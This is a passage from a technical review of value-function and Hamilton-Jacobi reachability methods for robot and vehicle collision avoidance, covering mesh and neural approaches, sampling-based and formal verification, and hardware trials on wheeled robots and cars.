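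| Obstacle ratio | Mesh and kernel: success / collision | Full mesh | Kernels only | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% / 0 | 100% / 0 | 100% / 0 | 91% / 1% |
| 10% | 100% / 0 | 100% / 0 | 88% / 1% | 78% / 3% |
| 15% | 98% / 0 | 90% / 0 | 42% / 16% | 45% / 15% |
| 20% | 91% / 0 | 89% / 0 | 36% / 29% | 43% / 21% |
| 25% | 86% / 0 | 84% / 0 | 39% / 42% | 15% / 23% |

At 25%, among runs that ended at the goal or in an obstacle, the grid crashed in 61% and the kernels in 52%. The grid seems safer than the kernels across all runs, but 62% of its runs ended in neither success nor a collision, and a robot that gets stuck has fewer chances to crash.

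The two mesh methods clearly did better than the others on crowded maps, but the difference between them is less certain. If the start is cut off from the goal on one map, all 50 runs on that map fail, so the 1,500 runs at each ratio are closer to 30 independent tests. The gap between 86% and 84% is smaller than the effect of a single map. The same applies to collisions. If all 7,500 runs were independent, seeing no crashes would put the true rate below about 0.04% with 95% confidence. If only the maps are treated as independent, up to 2% of similar maps could still produce crashes.

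The comparison also favoured the mesh. The kernel method used one length scale for all obstacle ratios, and its success rate halved when the ratio rose from 10% to 15%. A narrower kernel with more supporting states, or obstacles inflated by a few centimetres, might have prevented many of its crashes. The obstacles were squares aligned with the axes, so rectangular elements could match their edges exactly. The experiment did not test slanted or curved walls, whose outlines finite elements are supposed to follow better.

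The results from Xu and colleagues are good evidence that how the value function is stored matters. They do not show how finite elements compare with other ways of enforcing safety, because the study did not include a safety filter based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability or a constrained learning method.

### Seven state variables

In the second, harder comparison, the robot controlled the rate of change of its acceleration, which gave it seven state variables, and had to cross a 10 m by 10 m room containing up to ten obstacles of 1 m². For the mixed method, Xu and colleagues first computed a guiding trajectory that ignored the obstacles, then drew supporting states for speed, heading and their derivatives from near this trajectory. The size in the table is the number of position bins multiplied by the number of bins or supporting states for the other five variables.

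| Method | Size | Success with 0 obstacles | With 5 | With 10 | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mesh | $10^2\times3^5=24{,}300$ | 64% | 0% | 0% | 151 s |
| Full mesh | $10^2\times4^5=102{,}400$ | 70% | 0% | 0% | 428 s |
| Full mesh | $10^2\times5^5=312{,}500$ | 75% | 49% | 12% | 1,921 s |
| Mesh and kernel | $10^2\times200=20{,}000$ | 72% | 17% | 0% | 144 s |
| Mesh and kernel | $10^2\times400=40{,}000$ | 89% | 34% | 0% | 233 s |
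| Mesh and kernel | $10^2\times800=80{,}000$ | 91% | 42% | 9% | 407 s |

The largest mixed version took 407 seconds, about a fifth of the 1,921 seconds the finest full mesh needed. It succeeded more often in the empty room but slightly less often among obstacles. For a given computing time, the mixed method is clearly better. The full mesh that took 428 seconds never reached the goal among obstacles.

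Xu and colleagues attribute the weaker results among obstacles to kernel settings that need improvement. The guiding trajectory may also have contributed, because a detour requires headings and speeds that a path through the obstacles lacks. Fewer supporting states therefore cover those headings and speeds.

Neither method is practical with ten obstacles, because even the better one fails in 88% of runs. The faster one takes nearly seven minutes to compute a policy for a fixed map, and a new goal or a moved obstacle requires computing it again.

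### How a passage closes

Most failures of the mesh methods have the same cause, which Xu and colleagues demonstrate with a gap between two obstacles. With 20 cm elements, a 40 cm gap is two elements wide and has a row of free nodes down the middle, so value can propagate through it from the goal. A 20 cm gap is one element wide, and all four corners of each element in it lie on an obstacle. The coefficients at those corners are zero, so the value is zero throughout the gap and everywhere from which the robot must cross the gap to reach the goal.

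```
40 cm gap          20 cm gap

0---a---0          0---0
|   |   |          |   |
0---a---0          0---0
|   |   |          |   |
0---a---0          0---0

0 = node on an obstacle, value fixed at zero
a = free node
```

On crowded maps this affects much more than a few gaps. A corner inside the room touches four squares and is free only if all four are free. At an obstacle ratio of 25%, the probability of this is $0.75^4$, or 32%. If the main experiment had used 20 cm elements, more than two thirds of the nodes would have been fixed at zero and the goal would have been unreachable on many maps. The 86% success rate suggests a finer mesh, but the paper does not give the element size for those runs. Some of the remaining failures may have occurred because the random map had no route to the goal.

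The closed gap and the lack of collisions are probably related. In the earlier example of a robot driving away from a wall at 10 cm/s, the true value recovers almost completely within 5 cm. With a 20 cm element next to the wall, the value at 5 cm is only a quarter of the value at the first free node. The mesh therefore surrounds every obstacle with a strip of low values up to one element wide, which keeps the robot away from the wall much as inflation would. In a gap one element wide, the strips from the two sides cover the whole gap.

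This cannot explain why the robot stayed safe behind a closed gap. The value there is zero both on the floor and at the walls, so it gives the policy no basis for favouring one over the other. Xu and colleagues describe the behaviour in such regions as random, yet report no collisions in any simulation. A robot driving at random among obstacles for 700 steps (35 seconds) would probably hit one. Perhaps the program broke ties in favour of an action such as turning on the spot. On a real robot, it is safer to add an explicit rule to stop or hand over to another planner wherever the value is practically zero.

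### Refining the mesh locally

The obvious remedy is to use smaller elements in narrow places. Two elements across a gap are enough to open it, but they still lose too much value along the way. For a robot moving at random between absorbing walls, without steering or discounting, the value falls by the following factor for each passage width it has to cross:

| Square elements across the passage | Value falls by a factor of |
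|---|---|
| 1 | Passage closed |
| 2 | 62 |
| 4 | 28 |
| Exact solution | 23 |

Four elements across the width of a passage is a reasonable target. For a 20 cm passage, this means 5 cm elements. Using them throughout the 4 m room would take 6,400 elements instead of 400. If only one 1 m long passage needs them, replacing its five large elements with 80 small ones brings the total to 475, plus a few triangles to join the two sizes.

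Coarse elements can be good enough in open areas. Xu and colleagues (2019) steered a simulated marine vehicle across a 20 km square of ocean with currents. At a moderate current, the average travel time was 7.5 hours with nodes every 0.5 km, 7.6 hours with nodes every 2 km (about 100 nodes), and 7.7 hours with a grid of 400 cells. At one stronger current, however, the trip took 7.6 hours with the coarsest mesh and 6.5 hours with the finest. Each figure is an average of just ten runs.

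Xu and colleagues leave adaptive meshes to future work. *Adaptive Grid Refinement for Optimal Feedback Control* (Golpashin, Clark and Conway, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to use them. For problems with bounded, Lipschitz motion and costs, it proves that the error of a piecewise linear value function is at most its largest interpolation error divided by the fraction discounted per step. The earlier bound based on the Bellman residual has the same factor. Extra nodes are therefore most useful where linear interpolation is least accurate. If the value jumps between two nodes, shrinking the element does not reduce the largest interpolation error, which is another reason to place nodes on the boundary.

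Golpashin and colleagues trained a learning algorithm to add and remove nodes. Its inputs are a random point, the density of nodes there, the distance to the edge of the domain and the residual of the differential equation. On a two-dimensional minimum-time problem, the adaptive solver finished with 487 nodes and a residual of 4.45. A fixed grid had 1,502 nodes and a residual of 6.82, and took 258 seconds longer. On a spacecraft problem with six state variables, the trained algorithm cut the number of nodes from 5,002 to 1,343 with almost no change in the residual. None of these problems contained obstacles.

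This kind of refinement would miss a passage that the mesh has closed. Where there is no reward, a value of zero satisfies the equation, so the residual is zero and the algorithm would not add nodes and might even remove some. For a task that rewards only the goal, the program should check the geometry instead. It can search for a route from start to goal on the obstacle map, then search again on the mesh, moving only between free nodes that share an element. If the first search succeeds and the second fails, the mesh has closed a passage.

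In *Planning under Noise with Neural Operators*, Chen, Nam and colleagues (2026) use a different method to keep narrow passages usable. They point out that absorbing walls reduce the value that spreads from the goal along any long, narrow route, so they set the value function's slope to zero at the walls. A neural network then predicts the value function for each new map. Following the function's slope reached the goal from 84% of starting points on two-dimensional maps, and searching ten grid moves ahead for the highest value raised this to 94%.

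As the previous section explained, modeling obstacles as reflecting walls does not make the robot keep its distance from them. In tests where hitting an obstacle counted as a failure, Chen and colleagues' planner did at least as well as every other planner they tested at every noise level. But on three-dimensional maps its success rate fell from 92% at the lowest noise level to 16% at the highest. They acknowledge that a value function that treats collisions as failures would need a different boundary condition.

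Refining an absorbing mesh preserves the correct boundary condition but narrows the strip of low values that may have prevented collisions on the coarse mesh. A zero collision rate measured with 20 cm elements therefore does not guarantee a zero rate with 5 cm elements. If the robot needs a certain clearance, the designer should include it in the failure set before building the mesh and repeat the collision tests after refining it.

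## Training and checking neural value functions near the boundary

A mesh can place nodes on the edge of an obstacle, but only when there are few state variables. Singh and colleagues tried a grid for a bicycle-like robot with five state variables (two for position, plus speed, heading and steering angle). The grid had 51 × 51 × 12 × 12 × 51 points, or 19 million values, with only 12 headings, and a finer grid did not fit in memory. A neural network with three layers of 512 neurons has about half a million weights and also gives values at the states between grid points.

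However, the network has no nodes on the border. Training reduces the average error over many states, most of them far from the border. But the label "safe" or "doomed" depends only on the sign of the value. Suppose a network's safety value for the braking car is 0.5 m too high. At 10 m/s, it labels the car safe from 9.5 m instead of 10 m, and a car that starts braking at 9.5 m hits the wall at 2.2 m/s. At the same speed but 30 m from the wall, the same error doesn't change the label.

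### DeepReach and its two losses

Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, train a network $U_\theta(s,t)$ directly on the worst-case equation for the safety value, so nobody has to supply correct values. At randomly sampled states and times, the program computes two losses:

$$L_{\text{end}} = \big|U_\theta(s,T)-\ell(s)\big|$$

$$L_{\text{eq}} = \Big|\min\Big\{\ell(s)-U_\theta,\ \ \frac{\partial U_\theta}{\partial t}+\max_a\min_w\nabla U_\theta\cdot f(s,a,w)\Big\}\Big|$$

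The first compares the network with the margin function at the final time $T$, where the correct value is known. The second measures how badly the network violates the equation. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two. (Bansal and Tomlin put the weight λ on the equation loss, while Singh and colleagues put it on the terminal loss, so raising λ has opposite effects in the two papers.)

Only the terminal loss rules out the false solutions described earlier, because the equation loss is zero for them too. If the terminal loss has too little weight, the border can shift by centimetres with almost no increase in the total loss, but too much weight makes the network fit the equation badly even though it fits the final time well.

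Bansal and Tomlin use three techniques to make training work. They use sine activations because the equation contains the gradient of the value, and the more usual ReLU networks have piecewise constant gradients. They first train on the terminal loss alone. They then sample times progressively further back from $T$, because the value at each time depends on later values.

On a pursuit problem with three state variables, where one vehicle tries to come within 0.25 m of another, the network mislabelled 0.43% of the state space by volume. Networks with other common neuron types had errors about ten times as large. Training took 16 hours, far longer than a grid-based method would need for three variables. When the same problem was written with six variables, training took only 17 hours and the network was about as accurate.

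With nine variables, the method found states in which a pursuer can force two other aircraft to collide with each other. Analyzing each pair of aircraft separately misses these states. Bansal and Tomlin also say that prediction errors are inevitable, which makes theoretical guarantees difficult.

### ExactBC fixes the final time

Singh and colleagues remove the terminal loss and its weight. Their variant, *ExactBC*, writes the value as

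$$U_\theta(s,t)=\ell(s)+(T-t)\,O_\theta(s,t)$$

where $O_\theta$ is the output of the network. At $t=T$ the second term disappears, so the value equals the margin whatever the network has learned.

Satisfying the terminal condition exactly does not guarantee that the border of the doomed set is correct at $t=0$, when the planner uses it. The value is the margin plus $T-t$ times the network's output. Suppose the car is moving at 10 m/s, 8 m from the wall, with $T=2$ seconds. The margin is 8 m and the correct safety value is −2 m, so the network has to output −5. If it outputs −3.9, the value is $8-7.8=+0.2$ m, and the car is wrongly classified as safe. Because the output is multiplied by $T-t$, an output error of a given size changes the value most at $t=0$.

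The comparison covered four tasks, with five training runs for each method. DiffModel in the table adds the network's output to the margin without the factor $T-t$. The figures are the average share of the state space that passed a statistical check at the 99.99% level, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Task | State variables | DeepReach | DiffModel | ExactBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rimless wheel | 2 | 44.1% ± 4 | 41.1% ± 1 | 51.4% ± 3 |
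| Bicycle robot, five obstacles | 5 | 41.4% ± 12.1 | 35.4% ± 6.2 | 61.1% ± 7.9 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.4% ± 0.1 | 11.7% ± 7.1 | 33.4% ± 0.2 |
| Three aircraft | 9 | 62.3% ± 7.2 | 55.1% ± 26.9 | 68.6% ± 2.1 |

The wheel and the rocket have to reach a target, so their volumes count states from which they succeed. (The text says that DeepReach certified nothing for the rocket in any run, although the results list 0.4%.)

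Before the check, the two learned sets for the bicycle were almost equally good, with ExactBC matching 95% of the true volume and DeepReach 92%. The difference of 20 percentage points appeared only afterwards. The check applies a single correction to the whole state space, and the worst errors determine its size. If a network is accurate to 2 cm almost everywhere but overestimates the margin by 40 cm in one narrow gap, a check that tolerates no failures has to raise the threshold by 40 cm everywhere, and the robot loses 40 cm of floor around every obstacle. Singh and colleagues suspect that the narrow gaps between obstacles caused the difference in the bicycle results.

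Before the main training, ExactBC trains the network to output zero at the final time so that random initial weights do not produce large slopes there. For the aircraft, this step barely changed the average but reduced the standard deviation from 6.3 to 2.1.

### When the equation is too weak a guide

A network that satisfies the terminal condition exactly can still learn a useless boundary. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) trained an ExactBC-style network for a drone that moves only vertically and must avoid the floor and ceiling. The true safe set filled 26% of the space of height, speed and thrust setting. The network's safe set was much too large, and none of it passed the check.

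On a model racing car with seven state variables, the network's output stayed near zero, so the value remained equal to the margin and the learned value function classified no states as doomed. For the braking car, a value function equal to the margin has an equation loss equal to the car's speed, so the error is visible in the loss. Training still failed to correct this error on the racing car.

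Feng and colleagues therefore give the network approximate values to train on. For each of many starting states, a program tries 100 random variations of a control sequence, keeps the best and repeats this ten times. The label is the smallest margin along the best trajectory. An actual control sequence achieves this margin, so apart from time-step errors, the label never exceeds the true value. Training starts with the labels alone, then adds the equation loss while moving backwards in time. The program periodically recomputes the labels using the current network.

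| Task | State variables | Equation only | Labels only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2, plus thrust setting | 0% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Racing car | 7 | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 71.3% | 43.0% | 93.7% |

These volumes are verified at a level of 99.9%, which is less strict than in the ExactBC comparison. The obstacle covers just 3% of the quadrotor's state space, so a verified volume of 71% is worse than it looks. The racing car needed a lot of labels. Its verified volume was 0% with 150,000 starting states, 53% with 210,000, and 76% with 300,000. The method does not account for disturbances.

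A final training stage penalises states that the network labels safe although their labels are negative. The loss for such a state is

$$100\;\big|\hat U-U_\theta\big|\;U_\theta$$

where $\hat U$ is the label. The extra factor $U_\theta$ weakens the penalty near the border. At a learned value of 0.005, the total weight on the error is 0.5, which is less than the ordinary weight of 1. As printed, the formula is therefore effective against large overestimates but does little about doomed states just inside the zero level. Omitting this stage reduced the racing car's verified volume from 76% to 67% and hardly affected the other two tasks.

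### Where to sample states

Uniform sampling becomes wasteful as the number of variables grows. If the values that matter for a collision cover a tenth of the range of each of six variables, one uniform sample in a million falls in this region. With 65,000 samples per training step, the network gets one such state about every 15 steps.

Park and Tu (2026), in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, sample along trajectories instead. In each training step, the program does the following:

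1. It draws 512 starting states uniformly.
2. It simulates each one for 50 time steps, using the action that the current network rates best and the disturbance that it rates worst, with a little random noise.
3. It picks 4,096 of the roughly 26,000 visited states and computes the equation loss there.

As the network improves, the trajectories change and so do the training states. Park and Tu also write the value as

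$$U_\theta(s,t)=\ell(s)-(T-t)\,\rho\big(O_\theta(s,t)\big)$$

where $\rho$ is never negative, for example a square. This keeps the exact terminal condition and ensures that the safety value never exceeds the current margin. ExactBC does not ensure this, because its network can output a positive number inside an obstacle.

The next table compares the states labelled safe with the states that the learned policy kept safe in simulation. Each figure is the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union, averaged over three training runs, so 1 is a perfect match. The residual method samples more often where the equation loss is large. The last column gives results for the method of Feng and colleagues.

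| Task | State variables | Uniform | Residual | Steered | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pursuit | 3 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Racing car | 7 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Publisher-subscriber system | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

(The paper also reports "precision", but its printed formula divides by the number of states that are actually safe. That is usually called recall, and it does not show how often a state labelled safe is dangerous.)

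Steered sampling matched the method with labels on three tasks and took less time on all five, for example 51 minutes instead of 83 on the largest. It did clearly worse on the racing car. The car's equations divide by its speed and the square of its speed, so small simulation errors grow quickly and send the trajectories to states the real car would not reach. Park and Tu tried moving these states back into the permitted range or deleting them, but both fixes distorted the sample. Steered sampling is therefore a good first choice if the simulator is stable; otherwise, labels are safer.

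The 40-variable task also shows that a policy can be good even when the learned border is useless. With uniform sampling, the policy succeeded from 38.8% of states, close to the best method's 39.9%, but the set labelled safe contained none of the states from which it succeeded.

### Checking the border by sampling

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, give a check that treats the network as a black box. It needs a simulator and the policy that the network produces:

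1. Choose a threshold $\delta \ge 0$ and call every state with $U_\theta(s,0)>\delta$ safe.
2. Draw $N$ states independently from this set.
3. Simulate the policy from each state and record the smallest margin along the way.
4. Count the number $k$ of runs that enter the failure set.
5. Compute the failure share $\varepsilon$ that the formula below guarantees.
6. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, raise $\delta$ and repeat with new states.

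The formula asks how likely it is to see so few failures if the true failure share were $\varepsilon$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^{i}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le\beta$$

If this holds, then with confidence $1-\beta$ at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the set is unsafe.

*Scenario optimisation* derives the formula by treating each sampled state as a constraint and discarding the $k$ that fail, while *conformal prediction* derives it by ranking the simulated outcomes. Lin and Bansal prove that the common "split" version of conformal prediction reduces to scenario optimisation, so the choice between them does not matter here.

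For a level of 99.99%, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001. Lin and Bansal set $\beta=10^{-16}$, which makes an unlucky sample practically impossible. If no run fails, the sum has one term, $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, and the required number of samples is

$$N\ge\frac{\ln\beta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}=\frac{-36.84}{-0.000100005}\approx 368{,}396$$

Such high confidence takes fairly few extra samples, since even 99% confidence would take about 46,000. Failures raise the number further, to about 634,000 samples for the same guarantee with ten failures and about 2.07 million with 100. If each run lasts one second and each step 0.02 seconds, the case without failures takes 18 million simulation steps, which is manageable on a graphics processor.

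Accepting a few failures can enlarge the safe set considerably. For three vehicles with nine state variables in total, Lin and Bansal sampled 3,684,118 states, the minimum needed for a level of 99.999% if none fails. They certified 56% of the state space at that level. Lowering the level to 99.974% raised the certified share to 81%.

When the threshold removes too much, the network can be retrained on the simulated outcomes. Lin and Bansal do this with a loss that gives overestimates 1,000 times the weight of underestimates. For a rocket that must land while avoiding no-go zones, this increased the certified volume from 0 to 19% at the 99.99% level. For the three vehicles, where the original network was already good, the certified volume rose only from 78.2% to 80%.

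### What the percentage leaves out

A level of 99.99% is an average over the whole set, so the doomed states within it can be clustered together. On a 100 m² floor, 0.01% of the area is a 10 cm square. If that square lies in a doorway the robot uses on every trip, the robot could fail far more often than once in 10,000 trips.

A safety filter makes this more likely, because it lets the task policy drive the vehicle up to the border before intervening. If all the failures lie in a strip along the border that makes up 2% of the safe set, the failure share within that strip is 0.5%, or 50 times the certified figure. An engineer can test for this by drawing a second sample from states the vehicle visits in normal use with the filter on.

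The horizon also matters, because a short one can miss states from which a crash is unavoidable. The bicycle robot's safety value covers one second, but at 3.6 m/s with 2 m/s² of braking, the robot needs 1.8 seconds and 3.24 m to stop. If it were 3 m from a wall too wide to steer around, it would pass the check, because it travels only 2.6 m in the first second, and then crash in the next. To capture all such states, the safety value needs a horizon long enough that extending it no longer changes the set.

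The simulations also have to include worst-case disturbances, which Lin and Bansal leave to future work. Random slips in the simulator are no substitute, for the reasons given earlier, and a learned opponent may miss the worst disturbance.

### Proving it for every state

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, replace the sample with a proof. For a fixed policy that moves the system from $s$ to $f_\pi(s)$, they prove two statements about every state in the permitted range. With positive values for safe states, as elsewhere here, they are

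$$U_\theta(s)\ge0\ \Rightarrow\ \ell(s)\ge0,\qquad\qquad U_\theta(s)\ge0\ \Rightarrow\ U_\theta\big(f_\pi(s)\big)\ge0$$

The first ensures that no state labelled safe is in the failure set, and the second ensures that the policy never leaves the set labelled safe. Together they guarantee safety forever from every state in that set. They do not prove that $U_\theta$ is the correct safety value, and the verified set may leave out states that could be kept safe.

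A ReLU network is piecewise linear because each neuron is either on or off. A solver can therefore search for a counterexample with *mixed-integer linear programming*, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. If the solver shows that none exists, it has proved the statement. The second statement contains the value network twice and a network for the motion once. Each network has 64 neurons, so there are 192 on-off variables, and the search time can grow exponentially with their number.

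Yang and colleagues reduce the number of pieces by training the network so that neighbouring states activate the same neurons. For a planar quadrotor model, this cut the proof time from over two hours to 2.9 seconds. A fast search along the boundary also removes most counterexamples before the solver starts. The time in the table includes this search, retraining and the proofs, but not the initial training. The last column gives the share of states in the verified set, out of all the states the policy keeps safe.

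| Task | State variables | Time on a desktop computer | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 29 s | 94% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 35 s | 96% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 187 s | 91% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 186 s | 75% |
| Flat quadrotor | 4 | 58 s | 91% |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 255 s | 40% |
| Point mass | 4 | 370 s | 59% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 646 s | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 859 s | 40% |

The proofs succeeded on all nine tasks, but the arm and the cart lost more than half of their usable states. Retraining on counterexamples tends to shrink the safe set, since a smaller set is easier to prove safe. Without a countermeasure, the arm's set vanished. To counter this, Yang and colleagues add back permitted states from which the policy enters the set in one step.

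All of the tasks have six or fewer state variables, and Ganai and colleagues give six as the practical limit for grids, so formal verification does not yet cover the problems where networks are most needed. Where the motion was nonlinear, a second network replaced the equations of motion, and the proof applies to that network. The proof also assumes no disturbances. It is worth the effort for a vehicle with few state variables and an accurate model, but sampling is the realistic option for a quadrotor with 13 variables.

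### Signs of a bad border

The easiest error to find is a region inside an obstacle that the network marks as safe. The true safety value never exceeds the current margin, so the network is wrong wherever $U_\theta>\ell$, and this can be checked without simulation. Feng and colleagues trained a neural barrier function for the racing car whose safe set overlapped heavily with the area outside the track. Its volume was listed as 167%, which is impossible for a share of the state space. Park and Tu's formula rules out false safe regions inside obstacles, but it does not prevent errors in free space.

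The opposite check is whether there is a doomed region in front of each obstacle. If its border follows the wall at every speed, the network has probably learned only the margin function, as it did for the racing car. A plot of distance against speed, with the braking distance $v^2/(2a)$ drawn on top, shows this clearly.

Plotting failed simulations against their learned values also helps. If the values cluster just above zero, a small increase in the threshold removes the failures. Before retraining, Yang and colleagues found many counterexamples near the border of the learned set for the double integrator, which was larger than the true set. If some failures have high values, raising the threshold enough to remove them leaves little of the safe set. It is then better to find where they occur, add training states there and retrain.

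Results that vary widely between random seeds are a warning sign even when the average is good. With uniform sampling, the vertical drone's average score over three runs was 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Scores of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.50 would produce these figures, so one run probably failed badly. For the three aircraft, DiffModel's result of 55.1% ± 26.9 would be consistent with four runs near 69% and one at 0%.

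An engineer should train several networks, find out why the bad ones failed, and run the final check on the one that will control the vehicle, with states that were not used to train or select it. This check is needed even when the training loss is low, because Feng and colleagues found that a network with a low loss can still be far from the true function.

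## Applying the methods to robots and road vehicles

Every check described so far assumes that the model of the vehicle's motion is accurate. On a real floor or road, tyres slip more or less than the model predicts, commands arrive late and the map contains mistakes. Hardware trials test a method against these errors, but they are slow and expensive, so most studies report only a few runs.

### Two robots knocked off course

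Xu and colleagues tested their value function on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, in a 5 by 5 m area with a smooth floor. Its top speed was 1 m/s, enough to make it drift noticeably. Their policy sent commands directly to the robot, with no separate path planner or tracking controller to correct the drift. Two of the three layouts had seven obstacles about 1.2 m apart, and the third was a passage 1.2 m wide with two 180-degree turns. Their policy reached the goal safely in all four runs on each layout, while the kernel policy never reached it.

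Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 22%, or up to 63% if only the three layouts count as independent tests. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 runs without a failure. The evidence that the mesh policy is better than the kernel policy is much stronger. If the two policies were equally good, each made four runs on a layout, and four of the eight runs succeeded, the chance that all four successes belonged to the mesh policy would be one in 70. This split appeared on all three layouts.

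The gaps were wide compared with those in the simulations, which could be as narrow as 20 cm. The planner also left speed out of the state, which assumes that the robot can stop instantly. Braking at 2 m/s², the robot needs 25 cm to stop from 1 m/s, which fits within a gap of 1.2 m. From 3 m/s it would need 2.25 m, and the same model would be dangerous.

In a second experiment, people pulled a larger robot, a Husky, in random directions while it drove. In the run that Xu and colleagues describe, people turned the robot completely around, and it recovered and reached the goal. This run shows the practical advantage of a policy over a planned path, but one run is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and a hard enough pull towards an obstacle would cause a collision under any policy.

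### Swerving on a slippery road

At 15 m/s on a road with a grip coefficient of 0.3, a car can brake at about 2.9 m/s² and needs 38 m to stop. If an obstacle begins 35 m ahead, the car cannot stop in time, but it can still steer around the obstacle, because moving 3 m sideways and straightening up at full grip takes about two seconds, or 30 m. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) studies a situation of this kind.

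Their model describes the car's forward, sideways and turning motion, with tyre forces that level off as the tyres begin to slide. The failure set combines hitting the obstacle with losing control of the car. (The signs below follow the convention used so far, in which positive means safe. Jiang and colleagues use the opposite one.)

The method treats the vehicle and the obstacle as rectangles, each 5 m long and 3 m wide. It measures the gap between them along each of the four side directions and uses the largest as the margin. If the margin is positive, the rectangles don't touch. The margin can be smaller than the true distance. For example, if the gap is 3 m lengthwise and 4 m sideways, the nearest corners are 5 m apart but the margin is 4 m. A passenger car is about 2 m wide, so the rectangle also adds roughly half a metre on each side.

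For control of the car, the condition is

$$C_f C_r\,(l_f+l_r)^2 + m v^2\,(C_r l_r - C_f l_f) > 0$$

Here $m$ is the mass, $v$ the speed, and $l_f$ and $l_r$ the distances from the centre of mass to the front and rear axles. $C_f$ and $C_r$ describe how much more sideways force the front and rear tyres would produce if they slipped a little more. When the rear tyres reach their limit, $C_r$ falls to zero and the expression becomes negative, which marks an impending spin. When the front tyres reach their limit first, the expression stays positive even though the car hardly responds to steering, so the learned safety value has to account for this case.

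Jiang and colleagues scale the two margins to similar sizes and combine them with a smooth version of the minimum. The smooth version is never larger than the true minimum, so it is conservative.

The safety value was learned from recordings of five professional drivers, who made more than 300 avoidance runs in a production car. After mirroring and shifting, the recordings gave about 4.4 million data points. The function has six inputs: forward speed, sideways speed, turning rate, and the obstacle's relative position and heading. Training gives extra weight to states whose value is near zero, which marks the border between safe and unsafe states.

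The theory includes a worst-case disturbance, but the training formula uses only the next state that the car actually reached. The result therefore reflects typical disturbances on the test road. It also depends on what the drivers tried, so a state may be labeled doomed because no driver found a way to avoid failure. The discount factor of 0.99 can cause the opposite error, labeling doomed states safe.

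The learned value then becomes a cost in a constrained Markov decision process. The policy controls only the steering. The multiplier responds to the current excess over the cost limit, the accumulated excess and the trend. Jiang and colleagues compared this method with two variants, one that used the current margin instead of the learned value and one with the ordinary multiplier update. The simulation results are averages over ten training seeds:

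| Method | No collision | Back in lane at the target | Smallest safety value | Mean steering angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 100% | 0.019 | 5.3° |
| Current margin only | 100% | 70% | 0.001 | 5.9° |
| Ordinary multiplier | 100% | 90% | 0.017 | 6.6° |

No method hit the obstacle, so the experiment can't show that looking ahead prevents collisions. The methods differed in how they recovered afterwards. If each seed counts as one trial, a split of ten to seven or wider in favour of the full method would occur by chance about one time in ten, and the gap between 100% and 90% is one seed. The safety value in the table favours the full method because it comes from the same learned function that method trained on.

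Jiang and colleagues compared the policy with a conventional planner and tracking controller on a real car travelling at about 15 m/s with electronic stability control switched off.

| Measure | Learned policy | Planner and controller |
|---|---|---|
| Peak sideways speed | 0.67 m/s | 1.24 m/s |
| Peak turning rate | 15.5°/s | 32.1°/s |
| Peak steering angle | 5.0° | 11.3° |

Both cars avoided the obstacle, and the learned policy was much smoother. This single comparison used one stationary obstacle on a surface prepared to be uniform, so it shows that the policy transfers to a real car but not how often it would fail.

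### Racing with a safety filter

Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, tested a safety filter on a full-size electric car in October. They placed the filter between a professional driver and the controls, then told the driver to leave the track on purpose. The car stayed within the track boundaries in every session, at up to 20.8 m/s and close to 1 g of acceleration. The filter changed the driver's command 84% of the time and often reversed the steering near the edge.

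The safety value takes the assumed grip as an input, so Sahin and colleagues could test in simulation what happens when the assumption is wrong. Each row is based on 30 runs:

| True grip | Assumed grip | Runs that left the track |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |

Assuming too little grip can be unsafe here, although it is always safe in the braking formula, because a correction calculated for a slippery road can push a car with more grip off the track. In simulation, errors of up to about 0.10 caused no violations. The real car also stayed on the track with assumed grip values from 0.80 to 1.00 on a surface measured at 0.92, but Sahin and colleagues did not test it with the larger errors that caused failures in simulation. They drove the car only on dry pavement, on two test layouts.

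In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) trained a safety value function on 20 simulated tracks and used it to filter a controller's commands. On three new tracks, a deliberately poor controller crashed in 48% of runs without the filter and in none of 50 with it. They then adapted the function to a small remote-controlled car, which completed ten laps with the filter at an average of 1.07 m/s without a collision. Without the filter, it crashed three times in its first lap. A motion-capture system tracked the car's position because localisation with its own laser scanner drifted at higher speeds, so the test left out localisation error, one of the most common sources of error on a real robot.

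### Choosing the state and the margin

These vehicles needed different state variables. The Jackal's planner used three, Jiang and colleagues' safety value used six, and Sahin and colleagues' safety value used eight. A variable belongs in the state if changing it alone moves the boundary of the viability kernel by more than the clearance the vehicle can spare.

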